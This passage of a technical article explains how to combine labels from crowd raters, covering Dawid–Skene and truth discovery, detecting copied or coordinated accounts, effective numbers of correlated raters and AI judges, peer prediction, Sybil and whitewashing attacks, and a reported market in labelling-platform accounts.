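The square root could also be −0.8, which would make Rater 1's accuracy 10%. In this mirror solution, every correct answer is reversed and every good rater becomes a bad one. The full Dawid–Skene model has the same problem. In the example with five items, reversing the estimated answers to no, no, yes, yes, yes and swapping the two columns of every error table leaves the votes exactly as probable as before. The likelihood is therefore the same for both versions and can't be used to tell which is right. With four options there are 24 such versions.

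EM usually converges to the solution nearest its starting point. Starting from the vote shares is sensible when raters are better than chance on balance, because the majority is then right on most items. It fails if three honest raters face five accounts that always lie, because EM then estimates that the liars are highly accurate and the honest raters are reliably wrong. A few questions with known answers can show which solution is right, as long as the liars don't recognise them.

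Raters also need to answer some of the same items. The organiser can't learn anything about a rater's accuracy from an item that nobody else answered. If two teams never answer the same items, their accuracies can't be compared directly, and either team's estimates could be reversed without affecting the other's. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Dawid–Skene tables can generally be recovered, apart from the choice between mirrored versions, if at least three raters label enough items in common. Each rater's answers must also depend on the correct answer in a way that distinguishes all the options, which rules out someone who always says yes. Methods that compare raters only in pairs can also work, but they need further conditions, such as an expert for every option.

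"Enough items" can be a large number. In the three-rater example, suppose the organiser knows the two 66% agreement rates exactly and only has to estimate the 58%. With 2,500 shared items, the 95% interval for that rate implies an accuracy for Rater 1 of between 86% and 96%. About 140 gold questions would give a similarly precise estimate. With 100 shared items, the interval for the agreement rate includes 50%, where the formula divides by zero. More raters help, since each new pair provides more evidence.

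The formula also fails if the raters' mistakes aren't independent. If the two 70% raters copy each other, it estimates their accuracy at 100% and the 90% rater's at 66%. The next section covers this problem.

### How the methods compare on real data

Zheng and colleagues tested 17 methods on five datasets of crowd workers' answers. The table shows their results, in percent, on the four datasets where workers chose from fixed options. The first row gives the F1 score, which combines the share of matching products a method found with the share of its claimed matches that were correct. The other rows give accuracy.

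| Task | Answers per item | Majority | Single accuracy | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Karger, Oh and Shah | CRH variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 60.2 | 50.3 | 59.3 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 53.6 | – | 59.0 |
| How adult is a website? | 8.4 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 36.5 | – | 36.5 |

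Dawid–Skene did best on the products because its error tables account for workers' very uneven mistakes. Workers could reject a pair after spotting one difference but had to check every feature to confirm a match, so they missed many matches. Plain accuracy is a poor measure on this task because calling every pair different would be right 88% of the time.

GLAD's extra detail brought little benefit. On the products, it scored 11 points lower than Dawid–Skene and took about 15 minutes, compared with about a second and a half. On the websites, every method got only 35% to 37% right. On the fifth dataset, where workers rated emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, the plain average beat every method that weighted workers. Its average error was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for the CRH variant.

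Ibrahim and colleagues report results on three other datasets, all with two answer options. Dawid–Skene reduced the error rate from 34.9% under majority voting to 30.0% on the largest dataset (about 19,000 items), from 10.3% to 7.3% on another (800 items), and from 21.3% to 12.0% on the smallest (108 items). Karger, Oh and Shah's method did slightly better than Dawid–Skene on the smallest dataset, but its error rates on the other two were 52% and 40%. A spectral starting point for EM lowered the error rate on the largest dataset by less than half a percentage point and took 15 minutes instead of three seconds.

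An earlier study, *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014), was less favourable to truth discovery. It tested 12 algorithms that weigh conflicting claims from websites and other sources. On five real datasets, the best algorithm for each beat majority voting by an average of only three percentage points in precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct). Since these winners were picked after the results were known, an organiser choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain. The largest gain was nine points, on flight times, from an algorithm that also checked for copying between sources. A version without that check did worse than majority voting.

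Waguih and Berti-Équille also generated 9,120 artificial datasets, which let them control how many sources were wrong. In the harshest setting, 80% of the sources always made false claims and the rest always made true ones. When each item had only a few different claimed values, most algorithms did worse than random guessing. They improved as the number of values grew, because the false sources then disagreed with each other. False sources can't disagree this way on yes-or-no questions, because there is only one wrong answer.

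*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes an experiment that tested how better labels affect a trained model, using simulated crowd votes in place of the original training labels. For one type of classifier, Dawid–Skene labels gave F1 scores 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than majority labels, whether each item had three, five or seven votes. A simpler reliability-weighted vote was no better than the majority with three or five votes and gained only 0.6 points with seven. Because the voters were simulated, the experiment can't show whether real raters' mistakes are independent enough for the same gain.

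### Adding gold questions

An organiser can combine gold questions with truth discovery. EM can keep the known answers to the gold questions fixed in the E-step and use them along with the estimated answers to the other questions when it updates the error tables. The record of a rater who has answered ten gold questions and 200 ordinary ones is then based on all 210.

Zheng and colleagues found that supplying more correct answers generally improved results, but the gains varied a lot. There was little to gain on the tweets, where 20 workers had already judged each item. They also tried using 20 gold answers per worker only to set the starting weights. On the four tasks with fixed options, this changed most scores by less than two points, in either direction. The one large gain was on document relevance, where the single-accuracy model's score rose from 48% to 55%. The extra information didn't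 help at all with numerical answers, and the CRH variant's average error rose from 13.9 to 17.3.

These gains are small partly because a starting weight can lose its influence as EM runs, whereas a fixed gold answer counts in every round. The tests also used ordinary crowds, and gold questions are more useful when an organiser suspects that most accounts are dishonest, because agreement between accounts cannot reveal the mirror solution.

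### When a simple majority does as well

Weights from truth discovery, like those from gold questions, help only when they change decisions. If two of three independent raters are right 70% of the time on questions with two equally likely options, the best rule is to follow the majority unless the third is right more than about 84% of the time. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) identifies broader conditions under which a majority vote is guaranteed to match the best possible rule.

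A majority vote is also a reasonable choice when most raters have answered only a few items, because three answers are too few to estimate a rater's error table. Zheng and colleagues recommend it for organisers who have about 20 answers per item and want a very simple method. Even then, it isn't always the most accurate method. On the tweets, with 20 answers each, Dawid–Skene made 40 mistakes per thousand and majority vote made 67.

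For questions with fixed options, it makes sense to run both majority vote and Dawid–Skene. Dawid–Skene takes seconds, and an organiser can have an expert check some of the items where the two methods disagree. If the expert agrees with the majority more often, the model's assumptions are probably wrong for that crowd.

### Rewarding agreement changes the answers

The calculations so far assume that scoring raters doesn't change their answers. But if pay or reputation depends on the results, raters have a reason to say what they expect others to say. Suppose 30% of raters notice a detail that makes B the right answer, and the other 70% answer A. A rater who has noticed it will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time by honestly answering B, and 70% by answering A. Raters who want a good score will learn to ignore such details, and the organiser will lose the people whose judgment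 was most useful.

Raters can also stop looking at the items. If 90% of the items in a job are acceptable, everyone can answer "acceptable" every time and agree on every item. Honest raters who are right 90% of the time on both kinds of item would agree on only 82% of items.

Peer prediction is meant to reward raters for answering honestly. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed treating each rater's answer as evidence about what another rater will say. The organiser turns the answer into a forecast of the other rater's answer and pays the first rater using a scoring rule that gives the highest average payment to the most accurate forecast. If everyone else is honest, a rater does best by being honest too. But the organiser has to know in advance how raters' answers are related.

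Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) avoid this requirement for two-option questions in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. Their method rewards two raters by how often they agree on the same item, minus how often their answers match on different items. In the job above, raters who always say "acceptable" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. Honest raters match 82% of the time on the same item and about 70% of the time on different items, so they score about 0.12.

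Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that raters can still coordinate on something easy to see, such as by calling an answer acceptable whenever it is longer than average. If half the answers are longer than average, the raters will match on every shared item but only half the time across different items, for a score of 0.5. That is more than four times what honest raters score, and it takes almost no work. The paper proves that peer prediction can't avoid this problem when raters can coordinate on signals that are this easy to observe.

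They then consider an organiser who can have a trusted person check some of the items. The organiser could combine those checks with peer prediction, or could use a simpler scheme that pays raters according to the trusted judgment on checked items and a flat rate on the rest, without comparing raters with each other. They show that the simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees of honest effort than a large class of peer-prediction methods while requiring fewer checks. Raters gain nothing by guessing what the others will say, but the chance of a check and the payment that depends on it must be large enough to make careful work worthwhile.

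## Finding raters who are not independent, and discounting them

The log-odds weights from the earlier sections treat copies of one rater as separate evidence. Three copies of a rater who is right 70% of the time have a total weight of 2.54, so they outvote a rater who is right 90% of the time, whose weight is 2.20.

Gold questions can't reveal this copying, so the organiser has to compare the raters with one another.

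### How copies mislead truth discovery

Truth discovery estimates each rater's accuracy from how raters agree with one another, so two accounts that always agree can look like the best raters in the group. Suppose five honest raters, each right 70% of the time, label the same yes-or-no items as two accounts that belong to one person and give identical random answers.

The Dawid–Skene model can explain these votes in two ways. Either the honest raters are 70% accurate and the two accounts are guessing, or the two accounts are always right and the honest raters are guessing. The average log-likelihood per item, in natural logarithms, is −4.75 for the first explanation and −4.16 for the second. Over 100 items, the votes are more than 10²⁵ times as probable under the second explanation, even though the first is correct.

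This happens because the model cannot represent copying. Under the first explanation, the two accounts' perfect agreement is a coincidence, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 per item. Under the second, the honest raters' agreement is a coincidence, but raters who are right 70% of the time agree so loosely that this lowers it by only 0.10. A simple majority of all seven accounts would be right 75% of the time, while Dawid–Skene with the second explanation is right 50% of the time because it repeats the two accounts' guesses.

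EM doesn't always find the explanation with the highest likelihood, and sometimes that helps the organiser. If EM starts from the vote shares, the result depends on the number of honest raters. With five, the first round estimates the two accounts' accuracy at 64% and the honest raters' at 62%, because each of the two accounts always has the other agreeing with it. The gap then widens until the two accounts decide every answer. With seven honest raters, both estimates start at about 61%, the honest raters' estimate becomes the higher one in the next round, and EM settles on the right explanation.

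The likelihood still favours the wrong explanation until there are 16 honest raters. With between seven and 15, the organiser gets good answers only because EM has stopped at a local maximum, and a more thorough search would make the results worse. (These figures assume a large number of items.)

Unlike copies of a good rater, these two accounts would do badly on gold questions, with scores of about 50%.

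### The effective number of raters

The usual measure of dependence is the correlation between two raters' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always go wrong together. If two raters are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when ρ = 0 and on about 15% when ρ = 0.3.

If n equally accurate raters all have the same correlation with one another, their effective number is

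n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where researchers usually credit it to Leslie Kish. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. If each of n raters is wrong with probability e and their errors are independent, the share of raters who are wrong on an item has a variance of e(1 − e)/n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of raters, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent raters would produce the same variance.

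| Correlation | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A group of raters can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent raters, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is about 3.3, and ten raters are already worth 2.7. An organiser who goes from ten raters to 100 pays ten times as much but gains the equivalent of little more than half an independent rater.

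Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for sources that give numerical estimates. They found that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached a similar result for experts who state probabilities. He could calculate the equivalent number of independent experts exactly in some cases, but could only put bounds on it in others.

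An organiser who measures ρ from raters' answers instead of their errors will greatly overestimate it. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions because both usually know the answer. If yes and no are equally common, their answers have a correlation of 0.64. The formula would then count ten such raters as 1.5, when it should count them as ten. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for items with different true answers and then pooling the results. In its tests of AI models, two models at first seemed to have much more correlated judgments than the others, but the difference disappeared after this correction.

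The organiser therefore needs to know which answers are right. If it uses the majority's answers instead, any mistake that most raters share is counted as a correct answer. Gold questions avoid this problem but give a noisy estimate. For a single pair of independent raters with 100 gold questions in common, the measured correlation can easily be 0.2 too high or too low. An average over many pairs is more reliable.

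The formula also describes a plain average of the votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that for raw errors the formula is exact only if the raters' errors have equal variances. The average correlation also doesn't show which raters depend on each other. Suppose six of ten raters are copies of one another, the other four are independent, and each rater is right 70% of the time. The average correlation is 0.33 and the effective number is 2.5. The six copies always win a majority vote, so the group is right 70% of the time, no more often than one rater. If the organiser finds the copies and counts them as one rater, the majority of the five independent raters is right 84% of the time.

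An organiser who doesn't know which raters depend on each other can recruit people with different backgrounds or ask them different questions. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) proposed the second approach. To identify a dog's breed, for example, the system asks some workers whether the dog is small or large and others whether its nose is snub or long, then chooses the breed that best fits all the answers. Accuracy still fell when workers relied on common sources of information, and the method beat majority voting by more when workers' observations were independent.

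### What shared wrong answers reveal

Two raters giving the same wrong answer is more suspicious than two giving the same correct one, because both may know the correct answer, while there are usually many ways to be wrong. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this with how a teacher catches pupils who copied in a multiple-choice quiz.

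Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), turned the idea into a method for finding websites that copy from one another. In their example, five sources state where five computer scientists work. The first source is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, the fourth and fifth copied from it, and the fifth added an error of its own. A majority vote gets three scientists wrong. Copying is much more likely between the third and fourth sources than between the first and second, because the third and fourth agree on all five scientists, including three wrong answers, while the first and second agree on only three and are right each time.

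The method compares the probability of what two raters did if one copied from the other with its probability if they worked independently. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, set out the calculation for each item. Suppose both raters have accuracy A, each item has n equally common wrong answers, and a copier copies a share c of its answers and works out the rest alone. If the organiser knows the correct answers, the ratios in favour of copying are

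- both right: (1 − c) + c/A
- same wrong answer: (1 − c) + c × n/(1 − A)
- different answers: 1 − c

For the second ratio, two independent raters give the same wrong answer with probability (1 − A)²/n. If one rater copies the other on a share c of the items, then on those items they share a wrong answer whenever the original is wrong, which has probability 1 − A. Dividing this by the first probability gives n/(1 − A) for the copied items.

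If raters are 80% accurate and a copier copies 80% of their answers from another rater, a shared correct answer counts only 1.2 to 1 in favour of copying, and a disagreement counts 5 to 1 against it. A shared wrong answer counts 200 to 1 in favour when there are 50 possible wrong answers, but only about 4 to 1 when there are two options and therefore one wrong answer. Before the organiser considers the other items, three shared wrong answers count about eight million to one in favour of copying with 50 possible wrong answers, and 74 to 1 with two options.

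A platform with 1,000 raters has almost half a million pairs to check. Up to one in 74 independent pairs can reach a total of 74 to 1 by chance, which could mean more than 6,000 false alarms. The organiser therefore needs stronger evidence than 74 to 1 before it cuts anyone's weight.

A shared mistake is also weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is popular. Dong and colleagues adjust for this by replacing 1/n with the probability that two people who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. If one misconception accounts for half of all mistakes and 49 other answers share the rest, the 200 to 1 ratio falls to about 16 to 1. The evidence is even weaker on a question that most people get wrong. If only 30% of independent raters answer a two-option question correctly, two matching wrong answers count 1.3 to 1 in favour of copying.

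### Discounting copied votes

A copier may still do some honest work, so ignoring all its answers would waste information. In *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), the method goes through the sources that gave the same answer in turn. The first keeps its full vote. For each earlier source that it may depend on, a later source's vote shrinks by a factor of

1 − c × (probability that one of the two copied the other).

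Suppose three raters give the same answer, the organiser is 99% sure that each pair involves copying, and c is 80%. The second vote counts as 0.21 and the third as 0.04, so the three together count as 1.25 votes. With this discount, the three copies at the start of the section have a total weight of 1.06 instead of 2.54, and the 90% rater outvotes them.

When raters differ in accuracy, it matters who copied whom, because the rater who was copied should keep a full vote. Dong and colleagues look for a rater whose accuracy on the shared answers differs sharply from their accuracy elsewhere. Someone who is right on 90% of the answers they share with another rater and 60% of the rest probably copied the shared ones.

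The method estimates accuracy, copying and the correct answers in repeated rounds, like truth discovery. Dong and colleagues stress that it must consider copying from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copiers can win the early votes, and the method will take the mistakes they share for correct answers and miss this evidence of copying. In the five-scientist example, the discounted votes for one scientist's wrong employer still led in the first round, by 2.0 to 1.61. By the fourth round, the first source had gained enough credibility to reverse this. The final accuracy estimates were 97% for the first source, 61% for the second, and 40%, 40% and 21% for the third and its two copiers.

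A test on real data used 24,364 listings of 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookstores. The task was to find each book's authors, and the researchers checked 100 books against their covers.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar author lists | 89% |

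With 100 books, a difference of two points is only two books, but other evidence supports the gain over majority voting. Among all the books, the method that used both accuracy and copying disagreed with the majority on 143. The method was right on 119 of these, the majority was right on 15, and both were wrong on nine.

The data also show that being copied is not a sign of quality. The researchers took the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most, and a majority vote among those ten was right for only 58% of the books.

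Weighting by accuracy without checking for copying can be worse than not weighting at all. Dong and colleagues found that such methods did worse than majority voting in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers. The same happened with the flight times in the previous section.

Jiang, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers*, adapted the method to crowd workers. In a dataset of 120 workers who labelled online forum comments as good, bad or other, they replaced the answers of 30 randomly chosen workers with copies of other workers' answers. Their method's precision stayed above 85% in all their comparisons, and was on average 8.4% higher than that of majority voting and 7.4% higher than that of a version that assumed no copying.

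This result is encouraging because each question had only two wrong answers, so shared mistakes were weaker evidence of copying than they were for the bookstores. But the researchers created the copiers themselves. Real workers may copy only when they find a question hard, and independent workers also make the same mistakes on hard questions.

Dong and colleagues also tested their method against sources that deliberately spread a falsehood. With 25 other sources present, 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another couldn't change any answers. But four could change one answer if the one they copied from was otherwise always right and the copiers answered at random a fifth of the time. Changing five answers took more than 700 falsifiers of this kind. Copy detection handles careless copying much better than a planned attack on one item. Stopping such an attack requires a limit on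 what any group can change.

### Copying in preference labels

A preference label usually has two options, so each shared wrong answer is only weak evidence of copying, but the evidence can add up over many items. The table shows the expected results when two raters with 80% accuracy label the same 100 pairs, either independently or with one copying 80% of the other's answers.

| Result | Independent | One copies |
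|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 77 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 17 |
| Different answers | 32 | 6 |

An organiser who knew the correct labels could easily tell these cases apart. But with only ten shared items, the evidence for real copying is typically about 16 to 1. If one pair of raters in 100 involves copying, the chance that a pair with this evidence does is only 14%.

Preference datasets often contain much less overlap than that, and most of OpenAI's summary comparisons had only one label. An organiser who wants to look for copying has to plan to give the same items to many raters.

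The correct labels are usually unknown as well. The two raters in the right-hand column agree on 94% of items, but so would two independent raters who were each right 97% of the time. Their agreement rate can't show whether they are copying or excellent. The organiser needs gold questions or enough independent raters to judge which of their answers are wrong.

Preferences add another difficulty because two people can agree out of shared taste. Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of two people who may rate the *Star Wars* films similarly because both like science fiction. They also describe a reviewer who dislikes another's taste and always gives the opposite rating. On two-option questions, such a reviewer cancels the other's vote, and a method that checks only for unusual agreement will miss the dependence between them.

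To detect copying, the organiser can mix in some questions with many possible wrong answers, such as asking raters to mark the sentence that contains a factual error or to type in the correct figure. If two raters mark the same error-free sentence out of 50, that is much stronger evidence of copying than if they both prefer the worse of two answers. The organiser can then use the estimated dependence to discount their ordinary preference labels too, provided the raters work the same way on both kinds of question.

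### When raters use the same AI tool

If several raters paste the questions into one AI assistant, they will all repeat its mistakes.

Suppose nine independent raters are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 90% of the time. Then five of them start using an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and always submit its answer. Each of the five becomes more accurate, so their gold scores rise. But the five always vote together and form a majority, so the group's accuracy falls to 80%. Giving them more weight would only strengthen their control of the vote. If the organiser instead counts them as one 80% rater alongside the four independent ones, a weighted vote is right 86% of the time.

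Crowd workers took up these tools quickly. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports one of the first studies. Researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then used a classifier to detect machine-written text. They concluded that machines were already doing a large part of such crowd work. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) applied a similar method in July 2023 to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Its three estimates of the share of machine-written summaries were between 33% and 35%.

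Later results vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, admitting only Americans with approval rates above 98%. It flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals (3% to 19% and 71% to 91%) are far apart. Requiring a high approval rate did not keep out people who used language models.

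On Mechanical Turk, 41% of the participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. The researchers say this may indicate coordination. It could also mean that some of these accounts belonged to the same person, in which case their answers would be linked by that person as well as by a shared AI tool.

These figures come from surveys and writing tasks, where a language model saves a lot of effort. Preference raters may have less reason to use a model, since choosing the better of two answers takes one click, although reading two long answers carefully is also work. A click leaves no text for a classifier to examine, so the methods of the 2023 studies can't measure how common model use is among preference raters.

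Raters who use different assistants aren't fully independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on ChaosNLI, a set of 1,000 items in which the judge says how one sentence relates to another. The nine were worth about two independent judges, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.44. This estimate applies only to those judges on that dataset. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrong on about a third of the items. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be just as correlated.

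*RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations among 13 AI judges on three datasets of rated AI answers. The average was 0.49 on two datasets with reference labels from people, and 0.71 on a third with reference labels from GPT-4. By the formula above, any number of such judges would be worth at most 2.0 independent ones on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third. These limits may be too low. If the correlations compare the judges' scores instead of their errors, they partly reflect the judges' shared ability to recognise a good answer.

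An organiser can test whether raters share a tool by running popular assistants on its gold questions. If an assistant gets ten of them wrong, an independent rater with 70% accuracy should make about three of the same mistakes, while someone who submits the assistant's answers will make all ten. The best questions for this test are ones the assistant gets wrong and most people get right. If people also got each of the ten questions wrong 60% of the time, an honest rater would match all ten mistakes about once in 165 cases, which is too often for a platform with thousands of raters.

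The test can miss people who use a different assistant or who check the assistant's answers before submitting them. When it finds a group with the same source, the organiser can count the group's matching answers as roughly one vote. The organiser could also stop paying several people for the assistant's answer, get it once directly for much less, and spend the savings on raters who work without the assistant.

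## Making a new account cost something

Discounting copied votes works only on accounts that already exist. If new accounts are free and quick to open, a person whose accounts have lost their weight can open others, vary the answers a little and start again. No formula for weighting votes can prevent this on its own while accounts are free. Researchers have proved versions of this claim for computer networks, reputation scores and elections. Each proof rests on assumptions, and an organiser can avoid the result by arranging things so that one of them no longer holds.

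### What no formula can do when accounts are free

Douceur (2002) named the attack in *The Sybil Attack*. He asked how one computer on a network with no central authority can check whether two others have different owners. It can give them a task that one owner couldn't do alone, or it can rely on reports from computers it has already accepted.

Suppose the task is a puzzle that takes a minute on the slowest machine. An attacker with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass for 50 people. If everyone has to take the test at the same moment, the attacker can't do better. But if people can join at any time, the attacker can reuse the same machine every minute and open 72,000 accounts a day. Douceur points out that storage is an exception, because the network can repeatedly check that each account still holds a large file. Repeated checks are harder to evade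 than a single test, though the file would take up most of an honest member's disk.

If a new account needs ten existing accounts to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted accounts can vouch for as many more as they like. Even an attacker with one ordinary machine can get many accounts accepted if members test new accounts at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

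Douceur's result doesn't apply if a trusted authority certifies identities. It also doesn't apply if everyone has nearly equal resources, all members test all newcomers at once, and a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are attackers, but he considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. A company that runs a rating platform can be the trusted authority, but it still needs a way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity.

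Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied reputation scores that a system computes from what accounts report about each other. These reports form a network in which each link shows how much one account trusts another. A scoring method is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links, not the accounts' identities. Cheng and Friedman proved that an attacker can climb the ranking under any symmetric method by adding fake accounts, unless the method ranks everyone equally. According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, this holds even if the attacker can add only one account. PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

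As an extreme case, suppose 100 accounts rate each other and Alice's has the highest score. A low-ranked member then opens 100 fake accounts that rate each other exactly as the originals do. The two halves of the network now have the same structure, so a symmetric method must give the fake copy of Alice's account the same score as Alice's.

Attackers can exploit truth discovery's mirror solution in a similar way on yes-or-no questions if they can see 100 honest raters' answers and open 100 accounts that give the opposite answers.

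The solution is to treat some accounts differently from the start. The organiser can pick an account it trusts and let trust spread from it to others. In the max-flow method, each link between accounts can carry a limited amount of trust, and an account's score is the largest amount that can reach it from the trusted account. If honest people have given an attacker's account links that can carry 3 units of trust in total, no fake account that receives trust only through that account can score more than 3, however highly the fakes rate each other.

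But weighted voting adds scores together. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can still profit under max-flow because each fake account gets its own score. A hundred fakes with a score of 3 each total 300. A method can therefore rank every fake account low and still let the group win a vote, so an organiser who combines votes also has to limit the group's total.

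In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified the voting rules that never reward a person for casting extra votes under false names. He assumed that extra votes are free, that the rule treats all votes alike and all options alike, and that nobody gains by staying away. With two options, the most responsive rule that qualifies picks an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise tosses a coin. The only other qualifying rules toss a coin more often. Even a vote of 100 to 1 ends in a coin toss, because if it gave the majority a better than even chance, a voter facing one opponent could get that better chance by casting 99 extra votes. With more than two options, the rule picks two at random and applies the same test to them.

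Conitzer's result doesn't apply to a weighted vote, because weighting doesn't treat all votes alike. Weighting protects the organiser only if a large weight is harder to get than a new account.

### What a small price changes

Charging for extra votes makes a big difference. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assumed that each voter's first vote is free and each extra one costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. With two options that have both received votes, the best rule lets the leading option win with probability

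min(1, ½ + c × lead).

If an extra vote costs a fraction c of what winning is worth, the rule lets it raise an option's chance of winning by at most c, so a voter never gains more from it than it costs. When c is 1%, the organiser can follow the majority whenever the lead is 50 votes or more. Close results become rarer as the number of voters grows, so the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 100%.

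The result depends on each cheat paying alone. If supporters of an option can split the cost of extra votes, the best rule has to respond much less to the size of the lead. For a vote of a to b, where a is larger, the leading option wins with probability

½ + c × (1/b + 1/(b+1) + … + 1/(a−1)),

up to a maximum of 1. At c = 0.1, an option with 600 votes against 400 is certain to win under the rule for lone cheats, but has only a 54% chance under the rule for groups.

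An organiser who settles questions by majority vote has to compare the price of an account with the value of the decision. If accounts cost $100 each, someone who stands to gain $10,000 can buy nearly 100 of them and still profit, so a lead of a few dozen votes provides no protection. The same lead may be safe on a question worth no more than $50 to anyone.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's whitewashing

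Whitewashing also relies on accounts that are easy to create, but the attacker uses them one after another instead of all at once. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats it as a separate threat from the Sybil attack. Whitewashing limits how severe any penalty can be, because a rater whose weight falls below a newcomer's can start again with a new account.

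Under the shrinkage scheme from the section on gold questions, a rater who gets 10 out of 20 questions right has a weight of 0.41, while a rater with no record has 0.85. The bad rater can therefore double their influence by abandoning the account and opening a new one. If newcomers started at 0.41 instead, anyone with a lower weight would still gain by doing this. To make whitewashing pointless, the organiser has to give newcomers no more weight than the worst raters, which usually means a weight of zero.

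In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a cleverer arrangement could avoid punishing honest newcomers. In their model, people meet in random pairs each round and decide whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

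If people had to keep their names, the threat of retaliation would be enough to make everyone cooperate. When people can change names, a cheat can escape retaliation by returning as an apparent newcomer. One convention that still works is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating even when established members take advantage of them. This makes a new name less attractive than an old one with a good history.

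Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than requiring dues from newcomers. For example, the group could deter cheating without dues by threatening to stop cooperating altogether whenever anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation.

The average loss in the model is small. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, the average gain per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. Members also recover some of their dues later by taking advantage of the next newcomers. A rater who works for weeks without influence can't recover anything this way. The loss can also be much larger on a volunteer site. If new raters have no weight for their first 50 items and a typical volunteer gives up after 40, most honest volunteers will never affect the results.

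### What accounts cost in practice

People already buy and sell accounts on the platforms that supply AI developers with human labels. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes reporters posing as buyers and sellers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Most of the trade involved Outlier, which the data-labelling company Scale AI owns, but people also advertised accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

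Differences in pay drive this market. Outlier pays contractors the customary rate in their country, so the same work earns far more on a European or American account than on a Kenyan or Indian one. One man offered the reporters an Indian account for $25 and found little demand for it. A worker in a poorer country can buy a Western account or do the work for its owner and share the wages. One Kenyan worker said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half.

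A seller with a Kenyan phone number offered the reporters an account for $70, along with a proxy, a service that makes the user appear to be connecting from a home in another country. He claimed he had an account that paid $35 an hour. After they paid the $70, he demanded another $30 for a "fraud extension", and then another $50. They stopped after paying $100 in total and never received an account. Fraud among sellers therefore raises the real price of an account above the asking price. If only one seller in three delivers, a working account costs three times the advertised price on average.

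One of the reporters posed as a Spanish resident, and another man wanted to use that identity to open an Outlier account. He said he prepared ten such accounts a day, but nobody checked this claim. The sign-up process sent a code to the reporter's Spanish phone and then asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so it's unknown whether Outlier would have accepted the account.

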